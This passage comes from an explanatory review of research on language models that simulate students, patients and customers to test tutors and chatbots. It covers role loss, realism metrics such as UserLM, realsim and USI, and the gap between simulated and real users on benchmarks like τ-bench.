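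Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, has a larger effect. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write suitable replies to each kind of feedback, then trained two small models on those replies. Qwen3-4B's SFS rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a maths learning platform. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 0.45 and 0.09. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, the models were trained to match the researchers' idea of a good simulated student, which may differ from how children behave.

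A tester can also store the student's knowledge outside the conversation, as in KnowSim, the simulated learner that changes by fixed rules. *AdaTutor* (2026) instead uses a language model to update that knowledge, in a separate step from writing the reply. Its student might have mastered addition but believe that "twice" means "two more". After the tutor's message, one call to the model proposes a new state of knowledge. A second call writes the student's answer from that state and can't change it. Because the state is saved, the tester can return to the same point and try a different tutor's message. The first call may still credit the student with too much learning, but the tester can see which explanation led to the change.

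### Matching real students' mistakes

A simulated student can hold on to a misconception and still be unlike any real student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi. At each student turn in 382 of these chats, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the real one.

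When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering, did so 0.9% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model, a small version of Llama, did so 8.2% of the time. Even when given a summary of how the student behaved in that chat, including the student's mistakes, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 18.7% of the errors. Prompted models did slightly better than fine-tuned ones at matching whether the student was right or wrong, but only because they were nearly always right and the real students usually were too.

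To test a tutor, a model playing a student only has to make mistakes that fit the student's misconception, which is easier than predicting a particular student's next mistake. The same student might make a different mistake on another day, so nobody knows how high these percentages could go. The more serious problem is that models prompted to play students make too few mistakes of any kind, which leaves the tutor little to correct.

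In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. Each simulator learned first from many people's records in the subject and then from those of the person it simulated. In chess, the simulators matched their player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with a prompt. After advice from a coach, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

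Yang and colleagues count the second result as a strength too, because a simulator that ignores advice can't help train a tutor. But a student who accepts every correction would get full marks on this measure and zero on the SFS. The advice always pointed to the better answer, so the measure doesn't test whether the simulator would resist bad advice. Stronger evidence for the method comes from two chess tutors that Yang and colleagues trained, one with their simulator as the student and the other with GPT-5.4 as the student. Chess experts rated the first tutor as more accurate and more personal.

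Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a better simulated student, however. *ParaStudent* (2025) compares how simulated and real students engage with an AI tutor's feedback on new problems. On one engagement score, a fine-tuned model was off by 0.13 on average and GPT-5 by 0.21, but a second fine-tuned model, built on a different base model, was off by 0.22.

### Ranking tutors with simulated students

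For SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users rank assistants in the same order as people do. They paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The workers chose problems or topics that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards. GPT-4o then played each of these people in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a judge model rated the result.

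The simplest prompts described only the task. Others added a profile of the person: what they understood of the maths or wanted in the document, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as whether they gave brief answers or asked for explanations. The table shows rank correlations between the simulated and human ratings in maths tutoring, excluding conversations with only one exchange. Each of the 27 groups combines one tutor with one level of difficulty.

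| Details in the prompt | 427 conversations | 27 groups | 9 tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| And what the person understood | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| And how the person wrote | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| And how the person interacted | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| And all of these | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The maths tutors ranked in the same order with every prompt, including the plainest. People's average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, so some of these tutors were easy to tell apart. The profile helped with finer comparisons, such as how well a tutor did on harder problems. Its most useful details described how the person interacted. For example, a student who answers briefly and doesn't volunteer their reasoning makes the tutor ask for it.

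Surprisingly, describing what the person understood helped less than describing their interaction style, perhaps because the model did not keep to the description. The simulated student often ended with the right answer when the real person had ended with a wrong one. Dou and colleagues measured the match on wrong answers with an F1 score, which is 1 when the simulated students fail in exactly the same conversations as the real people. The score was 0.46 with the plain prompt, 0.50 with the description of the person's understanding and 0.58 with the interaction style.

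In document writing, the simulated users were poor at ranking the closely matched assistants by how the conversation went, but better at ranking them by the finished documents. The rank correlation over the nine assistants was 0.57 with the plain prompt and 0.90 with the full profile, which included the person's preferences for the document.

These gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation that the simulation then had to match. A profile may therefore give the simulation an outcome of that conversation in advance, such as uncertainty caused by a confusing tutor. Writing the profiles from the same people's conversations with other tutors would avoid this problem.

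### Scoring a tutor by the student's gain

Instead of rating the conversation, a tester can give the student an exam before and after it. Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, did this with 14 models as teachers and Llama 3.1 70B as the student. The student answered 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions, discussed each with the teacher for five exchanges, and answered it again. The teacher knew whether the first answer was right but never saw the answer options. The main score is the *absolute learning gain*:

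gain = accuracy after teaching − accuracy before teaching

The student, Llama 3.1 70B, began at 47.7%. With another copy of the same model as the teacher, it reached 58.7%, a gain of 11.0 points. The gain was 7.5 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher, 6.1 with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and 3.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shi, Liang and Xu conclude that good teaching depends on more than size or general ability. In a smaller test with three teachers, Llama 3.1 70B also produced the largest gains with two other models as students, so its advantage did not come only from teaching a copy of itself.

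It is less clear that the gains come from teaching. The student had no assigned misconception, and its second exam repeated the same questions with the conversation still in its context. It could have improved by inferring from the teacher's questions that its first answer was wrong, or by using its replies to reason further. Those replies were, on average, more than three times as long as the teacher's. The models tested by Do and colleagues usually corrected themselves after hearing only that they were wrong, so this benchmark needs a control teacher who tells the student only that. Any gain beyond the control's would be better evidence of teaching.

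Human educators also compared 50 pairs of conversations, where one conversation in each pair had led to an improvement and the other had not. In 39 pairs, most of the educators preferred the same conversation as the judge model. None of the educators noticed a teacher giving away an answer. This supports the judge model's assessment of the teaching, but it doesn't show that a person would have learned from it.

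### When the model plays the teacher

A tester needs a simulated teacher when the system being evaluated is a simulated student, as when a company checks Raphael before trainee teachers use him. The teacher has to challenge the student's misconception while giving every student the same help. A language model doesn't usually do this by default. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a model trained to be correct will usually just give a student the full answer.

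Xu and colleagues therefore kept their simulated teacher close to a script in the last of their four tests, using the lines a human teacher wrote in a recorded conversation. GPT-5 changes a line only if it no longer fits, for instance because the line mentions a step the new student didn't take. It may not add hints, corrections or pressure, and it doesn't see the original student's replies. All the students then get nearly the same lesson, but the simulated teacher can't follow up an unexpected answer as a person would.

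Do and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to simulate a teacher writing single replies. They gave the model a misconception and had it write feedback for a student who held it. To simulate a teacher who misunderstands the student, as real teachers sometimes do, they gave the model a misconception the student did not hold.

A tester could combine the two methods in one conversation with Raphael. The teacher would ask how he got 351, give him one problem that needs borrowing and one that doesn't, suggest a wrong explanation for his mistake, and only then teach him to borrow. A program could check his numerical answers against the digit rule, so the tester would need a judge model only for his explanations.

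### What real students add

A language model's parameters don't change when it chats with a tutor, so it retains nothing it "learned" once the conversation is no longer in its context. Tests with simulated students therefore rate a tutor by whether its messages help the model produce the right answer while they are still in its context, or by whether a judge approves of the tutor's conduct. Neither measure guarantees that a person taught by the same tutor could solve a new problem alone a week later.

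These measures can disagree even with human users. In the maths conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, people rated Phi-3 medium 5.7 out of 10 and GPT-4o 8.4, but they submitted correct solutions about equally often, 79% of the time with Phi-3 medium and 78% with GPT-4o. Only 33 of the conversations were with Phi-3 medium, and people chose their own problems, so the two tutors may not have been equally effective. The example still shows that a tester has to choose whether to count ratings or correct solutions.

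Help can even do harm that appears only later. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which AI help without safeguards improved students' performance during practice but made them do worse afterwards on their own. A simulated student that can still see the conversation while taking the second exam could not reveal this harm.

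Northcutt and colleagues tested 2,383 people, most of them students aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. Participants took a test, spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, then took a second test with new questions and no help. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos. Those with a human tutor improved by 0.6 points more than those with an AI tutor, a difference small enough to meet the study's criterion for equivalence. Because nobody practised alone, the study can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of practice. It also didn't test whether the gains lasted.

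Some AI tutors that did poorly on measures of teaching quality still matched human tutors on learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the reason. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds across models, and people wrote more messages to the faster ones. In the maths sessions, more messages were associated with more correct practice, which was associated with larger gains. These are only correlations, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions. A test with simulated students would miss any such effect, because they don't get bored while waiting.

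Most studies of AI tutors do not measure learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. They argue that claims about learning require evidence from real learners.

Tests with real students can also show which students benefit. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulated results for a university tutoring system with a classroom pilot. The simulation was accurate for simple questions and answers. For tutoring, it gave a single average score, which didn't reveal an effect on students who knew less to begin with. The researchers saw that effect only when such students used the system.

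## Where the played role departs from a real person

The patients' excessive fluency and the students' ability to subtract when they were supposed to lack it were failures specific to those roles. Two other failures can occur in any role. The simulated partner may drop its role and start talking like the other party in the conversation, which is called *role loss*. Or it may keep its role but play it as few people would, which is harder to notice because each message can look plausible by itself.

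### When the customer starts to talk like the hotel

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, measured how often role loss happens. One prompted model played a customer and another played a seller in a hotel booking, a car sale or an order for industrial supplies. Each had goals the other could not see. The study combined 22 customer set-ups with three seller set-ups, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations.

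In one of these, GPT-5 played a hotel agent and confirmed a room at $140 for a Mr Smith. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Mr Smith's side, answered "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. In a car sale, the seller asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied like a dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the price at $35,000, and the seller agreed.

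GPT-4o checked each completed conversation for role loss by either side and identified the message where it occurred. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of its judgments, but other judge models found more role loss. In another sample, GPT-4o found it in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The rates below are therefore better for comparing models than as exact frequencies.

| Model playing the customer or patient | Role loss in sales | Role loss in a medical check-up |
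|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the type of sale | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None found |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None found |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |

Letting a model reason before it answers hardly helped. Reasoning models lost their role in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% without reasoning, and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high effort. The reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues could read rarely included a check on whether a message suited the model's role.

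A tester who checks only whether the conversation reached its goal would miss role loss, because 93% of all conversations ended in a sale. The role-loss rates cover only those conversations, so they don't show whether role loss affects the chance of a sale.

Role loss began late, at turn 7.6 on average in conversations that averaged 9.6 turns. This would be the fourth exchange if a turn is one agent's message, as the paper defines it, or around the eighth if turns are counted separately for each agent, as they are for the paper's 12-turn limit. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Another possible reason is that sales end with confirmations and polite goodbyes, which service staff usually write. Mr Smith's representative lost its role while repeating the confirmation it had just received.

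### Why the assistant's habits return

Shekkizhar and colleagues propose that the cause is training. Companies train chat models to act as assistants, booking agents and other service staff, while people take the customer's side. A model told to play a customer therefore has to act against its training, and it may slip back into the service role. This would explain why the model playing the customer lost its role more often than the one playing the seller in all three kinds of sale.

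The comparison between customers and sellers isn't quite fair, though, because the study used a wide range of models as customers but only three as sellers, and the researchers describe those three as less prone to role loss. They also did not directly test whether assistant training causes role loss. It can't fully explain the problem, because GPT-5 and the Llama models are trained as assistants too and rarely lost the customer's role.

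*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by provoking role loss deliberately. In its test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulated user then writes the next message. If it answers the question, it has taken over the assistant's job. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 80%.

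An assistant version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters stayed in the role 63% of the time. After Naous and colleagues trained the same model on messages from real users, it did so 95% of the time. Such training can therefore largely correct the problem, which fits the idea that a lack of it is the cause. However, the test has no human baseline, and some real people would probably guess an answer too.

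If the explanation is right, a model should stay in the role of a listener or teacher more reliably than in the role of a speaker or student, since listeners and teachers resemble an assistant. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

### What a prompt can prevent

An evaluator's first response to role loss would probably be to write a clearer role prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three levels of detail.

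| Role prompt | What it tells the hotel customer |
|---|---|
| Minimal | You are a customer agent |
| Behavioural | You need a room and are comparing offers to find the best value |
| Identity boundary | You represent only the customer and are not responsible for the hotel's success |

The more explicit prompts helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed to stay in its role in about two thirds of conversations with each of these prompts. DEP's instruction, "I respond as a Speaker", is closest to the minimal prompt.

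Changing the reply format worked better. For each reply, the model had to fill in one field with a short description of its role and another with its message, and a program passed only the message to the other side. In a DEP-style test, the first field might contain "a tenant whose landlord is selling the building", which the evaluated chatbot would never receive.

With this format, role loss fell to 9% across 24 set-ups with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The format couldn't be tested on the Gemini 2.5 models because they had trouble combining it with tools. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash raises the overall averages, comparing 9% with 32.8% or 37.7% exaggerates the improvement. Still, the fix adds almost no overhead, and testers can easily add it to most simulated partners.

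Reminding the model of its role within the conversation failed. Every few turns, a program added the role description to the end of the model's own previous message, and the model began to imitate these reminders. In one case, a model playing a customer, which was already talking like a hotel agent, asked if it could help with anything else, then wrote out the reminder's heading and "You are a customer agent." The two-field format avoids this because the program removes the role description before anyone else sees it.

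### What carries over to social chat

Negotiations differ from social conversations because the two sides want different things and one of them has to confirm a deal at the end, which could affect the results. The study's closest scenario to a social conversation is a medical check-up, where a doctor advises a patient and nobody is selling anything. Most models lost their role much less often in the check-up than in the negotiations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the difference in authority between doctor and patient keeps the roles distinct, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse as a patient than as a customer.

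When a model did drop the patient role, the lapse would have spoiled a test of the doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a patient with diabetes, thanked the doctor and then explained the patient's own blood sugar readings to the doctor, saying "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". The equivalent in a test of emotional support would be a frightened speaker who starts to comfort the chatbot or recommend coping strategies.

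Role loss is harder to recognise in social chat than when a simulated customer confirms a hotel's booking. People in distress often say something kind to the listener, and some know a good deal about coping strategies. A judge model would need examples of both ordinary politeness and a simulated person taking over the listener's role. Clinicians described the simulated patients who proposed their own solutions within a few exchanges as too self-aware, but these patients may have been partly losing their role.

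An unhelpful chatbot may also lead the partner to take over the chatbot's role. In one order for supplies, the seller had no details about the batteries the customer wanted. The customer, played by OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, then formally offered to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. The multiple-choice test also relies on an assistant that can't answer. If a chatbot responds to an anxious tenant by talking about its own troubles, the simulated tenant might start to console it.

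A tester should be careful about deleting conversations with role loss, because if poor chatbots provoke more of it, deletion removes some of their worst performances. It is better to report the rate of role loss for each chatbot and repeat the affected situations with the two-field format. DEP's three exchanges leave less time for role loss than longer tests do, but in the few conversations where it happened, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 lost their roles at around turns 3 and 4 on average.

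### In role, but not like a person

A model can stay in its role throughout a conversation and still be unrealistically easy for the chatbot to deal with. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, using a framework called realsim. They selected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including job applications, songwriting and mental health. In each, the user had sent at least four messages about a single task.

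A model summarised each task in under 20 words, leaving out personal details. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Six came from three models that each played both a generic "human user" and a more specific person, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The seventh was UserLM, the 8-billion-parameter model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages.

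Liu and colleagues compare the whole set of simulated conversations with the whole set of real ones on eight dimensions: what users ask for, what feedback they give, the emotions they express, the personal details they reveal, what they seem to know, how much they write, how complex their language is, and how many errors they make. Comparing whole sets can reveal faults that are invisible in a single conversation, such as too many users being cheerful and thanking the chatbot.

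For dimensions with categories, the study uses *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages. This is the same measure used to compare the chatbots' replies to people with their replies to DEP's speaker. If real messages are 80% neutral, 10% joyful and 10% sad, and simulated ones are 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is (20 + 20 + 0) / 2 = 20.

| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance: requests | Distance: feedback | Distance: emotion | Distance: personal details |
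|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.2 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.1 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific | 524 | 3.0 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific | 2,102 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.0 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, specific | 412 | 2.0 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |
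| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |

Real people wrote about 21 words per message. GPT-5.2 in its specific role wrote about 300, although its prompt described people as lazy typists who make mistakes and spread information over several messages. Most of the prompted simulated users also made far fewer errors than real people did.

The prompted users told the chatbot more about their relationships, past activities and plans. Since the task summaries left out personal details, the models must have invented nearly all of this. When simulated users volunteer such details, evaluators can overlook a chatbot's failure to ask for them.

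Simulated users also expressed more joy and gave much more praise than real people, similar to the gratitude of DEP's speaker. GPT-5.2 came very close to people's range of emotions, but its feedback was still far from theirs. So a newer model may sound emotionally natural but still be too easily satisfied, which gives the tester few chances to see how the chatbot handles complaints.

The prompted models themselves are probably the main cause of these gaps. They and UserLM all talked to GPT-4o-mini, but UserLM's feedback was much closer to that of real people. Better answers from GPT-4o-mini could still explain some of the praise, because the real users had talked to other chatbots. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for gaps this large, although the labelling model was only moderately accurate on feedback (F1 scores of about 0.8 for the two most common categories).

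Real and simulated users also asked for different things. In conversations about job applications, real people mostly told the chatbot to write or change a text, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, more often asked how to improve a CV. An evaluation with that simulated user would mainly test the chatbot's advice, even though most people want it to do the writing.

These are task-focused conversations, and only 62 of them concern mental health, so the figures can't simply be applied to social chat. A person who wants comfort may well write more and reveal more than someone who needs a CV. A tester who has real conversations from the kind of chatbot being evaluated can still apply the method.

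### More detail in the persona

When Liu and colleagues gave the models a more specific person to play, feedback and requests hardly changed, as the table shows. But all three models wrote more, and their personal details moved much further from those of real users. A model told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic apparently tells the chatbot so, even where a real patient may not, such as in a question about breakfast.

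These personas described who the person was in fewer than ten words, but not how they talked. In SimulatorArena, details of how people interacted were the most useful for simulating maths students. A longer persona may therefore help if it limits what the partner says, but adding biographical facts gives the model more to talk about.

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Know You First and Be You Better*, also see reliance on ready-made profiles as a weakness, along with role confusion. They use *implicit profiles* instead, which include traits users don't state outright, such as personality. Their simulator, USP, stayed in the user's role in 98% of the multiple-choice tests, slightly more often than UserLM. But USP is also trained on real users' messages, so the result doesn't show how much the profiles contribute.

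### Training a model to write as the user

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to write the user's messages in a conversation rather than the assistant's. They took 343,951 conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. The model learned to write the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped writing.

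| Measure | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | UserLM | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 80% | 94% | Not measured |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 15 | 64 | – |
| Average likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3% | Under 1% | 80% | 90% |

GPT-4o is the better assistant of the two prompted models, but GPT-4o-mini did better on the first two measures, so a tester can't assume that the most capable model will be the best simulated user.

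On realsim, UserLM came closer to real people than any prompted model in requests, feedback and personal details. Part of this lead may come from overlap with its training data. Realsim takes many of its real conversations from WildChat, and Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on about 90% of their cleaned WildChat conversations, so the model had probably already seen many of realsim's. Liu and colleagues mention the overlap and expected it to help UserLM. It can't explain all of UserLM's advantages, because the measure of when to end a conversation in the table above comes from PRISM, a separate collection, and the role test uses questions from another dataset.

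UserLM also needs many restrictions, because its developers found its unfiltered messages too poor for full simulations. They blocked it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", rejected messages under three or over 25 words, and regenerated any that were word-for-word repeats. They also stopped it from ending the conversation, so the simulations didn't use one of its main strengths, its ability to judge when to stop. Liu and colleagues applied the same word limits, which partly explains why UserLM wrote only 90 words per conversation. Its vocabulary was much less varied than people's, while the prompted models' vocabulary was much more varied.

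A simulated user that follows its instructions less closely can also change the task. In simulated coding and maths conversations, UserLM often added requirements that were not in its instructions, which GPT-4o almost never did when it played the user. Real users do change their minds, but when a simulated user adds requirements, a tester comparing two chatbots has to check that both received equally difficult requests.

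Wu, Choi and colleagues argue in *HumanLM* (2026) that training a model to copy people's words teaches it the wrong thing. In one of their examples, the model picks up a user's fondness for emojis but misses the point the user would have made. Exact wording is a poor target because the same person might express disagreement through sarcasm one day and blunt criticism the next.

HumanLM therefore learns to describe the beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and communication style behind a user's reply, given the situation and usually a profile of the user. A judge model scores how well these descriptions fit the person's real reply, and reinforcement learning trains HumanLM to produce descriptions that score higher. HumanLM also learns to write a complete reply after reasoning about these points.

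On six collections of real messages, Wu and colleagues had a separate judge model score how well each simulated reply matched what the person had written. HumanLM scored 16.3% higher on average than the best alternative for each collection. For conversations with AI assistants, the collection closest to chatbot evaluation, the gain was only 4.3%. HumanLM scored about 6 out of 100 on that collection, and UserLM scored 2.5.

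HumanLM had advantages over UserLM in that comparison because it was trained on earlier messages from the same conversations and for the kind of score used in the test. UserLM was trained to write like users in general, which can make it a reasonable conversation partner even when it fails to predict what a particular person said next. The low scores show how hard that prediction is, but most evaluations, such as those with simulated students, don't depend on it.

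Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and compare their answer with replies from three models. HumanLM's reply was the most similar 41% of the time, against 31% for the same base model without the extra training. This suggests that HumanLM captures people's opinions better, but each participant wrote only one reply, so the study doesn't show whether HumanLM would remain believable over ten exchanges with a chatbot.

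Neither model was trained specifically to play a DEP-style speaker. WildChat users mostly want an assistant to do something for them, and people who turn to a chatbot for company may write very differently. A simulator for social chat would ideally be trained on real conversations of that kind, but these are private and hard to obtain.

### Checking each message before sending it

A tester who has no such data can have a model inspect the partner's messages during the conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) does this in a benchmark for assistants that look up information with software tools. After the simulated user drafts a message, a *checker* looks for eleven faults, such as repeating a request, ignoring what the assistant said or claiming to have received information that the assistant never gave. If it finds any, a *fixer* rewrites the message. The same model, Qwen3-32B,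 does all three jobs.

Gholami and colleagues tested the rewriting on 1,272 finished messages, leaving the preceding conversation unchanged. The checker flagged 42.7% of them, and the fixer rewrote 536. A separate program with fixed rules counted 335 faults in the original versions of these messages and 197 in the new ones, a fall of 41.2%. That program counts some of the same faults as the checker, so a comparison by people is more convincing. People who did not know which version was new preferred the rewritten message in 76 of 120 pairs.

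How often people preferred the rewritten message depended on the fault being fixed. They chose it about three times out of four when the checker had found that the original ignored the assistant, repeated something or failed to move the conversation on. When the only complaint was a reused sentence pattern, the most frequent complaint, the preference could have been due to chance. When the complaint was wordiness, people preferred the original in 14 of 19 pairs, perhaps because the fixer had cut something useful. Scores for whole conversations rose only from 0.862 to 0.871.

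None of the eleven checks covers role loss, and the checker missed a case of it in one published conversation. The assistant, GPT-4o-mini, could not find the date of a basketball team's first home game. The simulated user then answered its own question with a date and an opponent that had not appeared anywhere in the conversation.

Some of the checks may also make the partner less like a person. Real people repeat themselves, ask vague questions and ignore what the chatbot asked them, and the checker counts all of these as faults. After rewriting, 43% of messages in the human comparison began by acknowledging the assistant's last reply, up from 20%. This makes the conversation smoother, but realsim suggests that simulated users are already too easy to talk to.

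Testers can't rely on a judge model to detect how a simulated user differs from a real person. Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the realism of users in simulated conversations and in dialogues that people had written for an older benchmark. The simulated users scored about 0.76 out of 1 and the human-written ones 0.58. The comparison is rough because the human-written dialogues were often shorter and involved a different assistant. Still, a tester who keeps adjusting a simulated user until a judge model rates it as realistic may be making it less like real users.

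For a social test, the checker could use a much shorter list and flag only messages that comfort or advise the chatbot as if their roles were reversed, contradict the role prompt, or refer to something the chatbot never said. It would ignore typos, repetition and vague answers. Nobody has tested such a list, so the tester would still need to compare the resulting messages with real users' messages, as realsim does.

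## Whether a simulated partner changes the verdict

A simulated user can be too polite, too wordy and too easy to please without leading a developer to a wrong decision. Suppose people rate chatbot A at 3.6 out of 5 and chatbot B at 3.8. If simulated users rate them at 4.2 and 4.4, both scores are too high, but B still scores higher. If the simulated ratings are 4.2 and 4.0, the developer releases the worse chatbot. Even a correct average can hide differences between groups. A's 3.6 may combine 4.0 from native speakers with 3.2 from language learners, while simulated users give it 3.6 whichever group they play.

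A tester may therefore need to know whether each chatbot's score is accurate, whether the ranking of the chatbots is correct, and whether both hold for every kind of user. Most of the evidence comes from customer service, where researchers can give a person and a model the same task and have a program check the result.

### The same tasks with people and with models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "Sim2Real gap" from robotics, where machines trained in simulation often do worse in the real world. The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers. Each of its 165 tasks describes what a customer wants, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

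In the study, 451 people played the customers. They were in three groups that each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. The human figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap, although 77.8% is probably a little inflated because it is the highest of 31 results. The agent did worse with each of four models trained to imitate users or human characters, including UserLM, than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complex instructions, not to greater realism.

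The task of returning an air purifier shows why the general-purpose models made the agent's job easier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and a postcode, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

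The score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulated customers, a difference of several percentage points between their published results may not reflect any difference between the agents.

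### An index of resemblance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six comparisons into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 cover four kinds of behaviour, each based on several measured habits. If M is the simulated users' figure for a habit and H is people's, the habit scores

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. The score is therefore 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100.

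ECE, the *expected calibration error*, compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human partners. The researchers sort the tasks by difficulty into five groups, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

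The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

| Part of the index | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2: how much information is given, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3: questions and signs of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4: reactions such as frustration or a change of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
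| Agent's success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 |

About seven of the 17 points between DeepSeek and people come from communication style, and less than one comes from the agent's success. A tester who only wants the agent's task completion rate could use DeepSeek with some confidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates even better, with an ECE of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its USI was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher USI, 73.5, but a worse ECE, 0.172. A simulator's USI is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives the right success rate, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues advise reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

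### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

For social chatbots, the ratings matter more than the success rate. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on nearly every measure of the experience. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher for human-likeness on a three-point scale and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again on a five-point scale. They were slightly lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task.

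People also disagreed with the program, judging the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. So the program's verdict barely predicted whether customers thought they had got what they wanted. Some of the disagreement probably comes from requests that company policy forbids, where the program passes an agent for correctly refusing but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. The customers could be wrong too, since they couldn't see the database, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. Still, the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is a difference in the program's verdicts, and we can't tell from the study how much simulated customers would have changed the verdicts of real ones.

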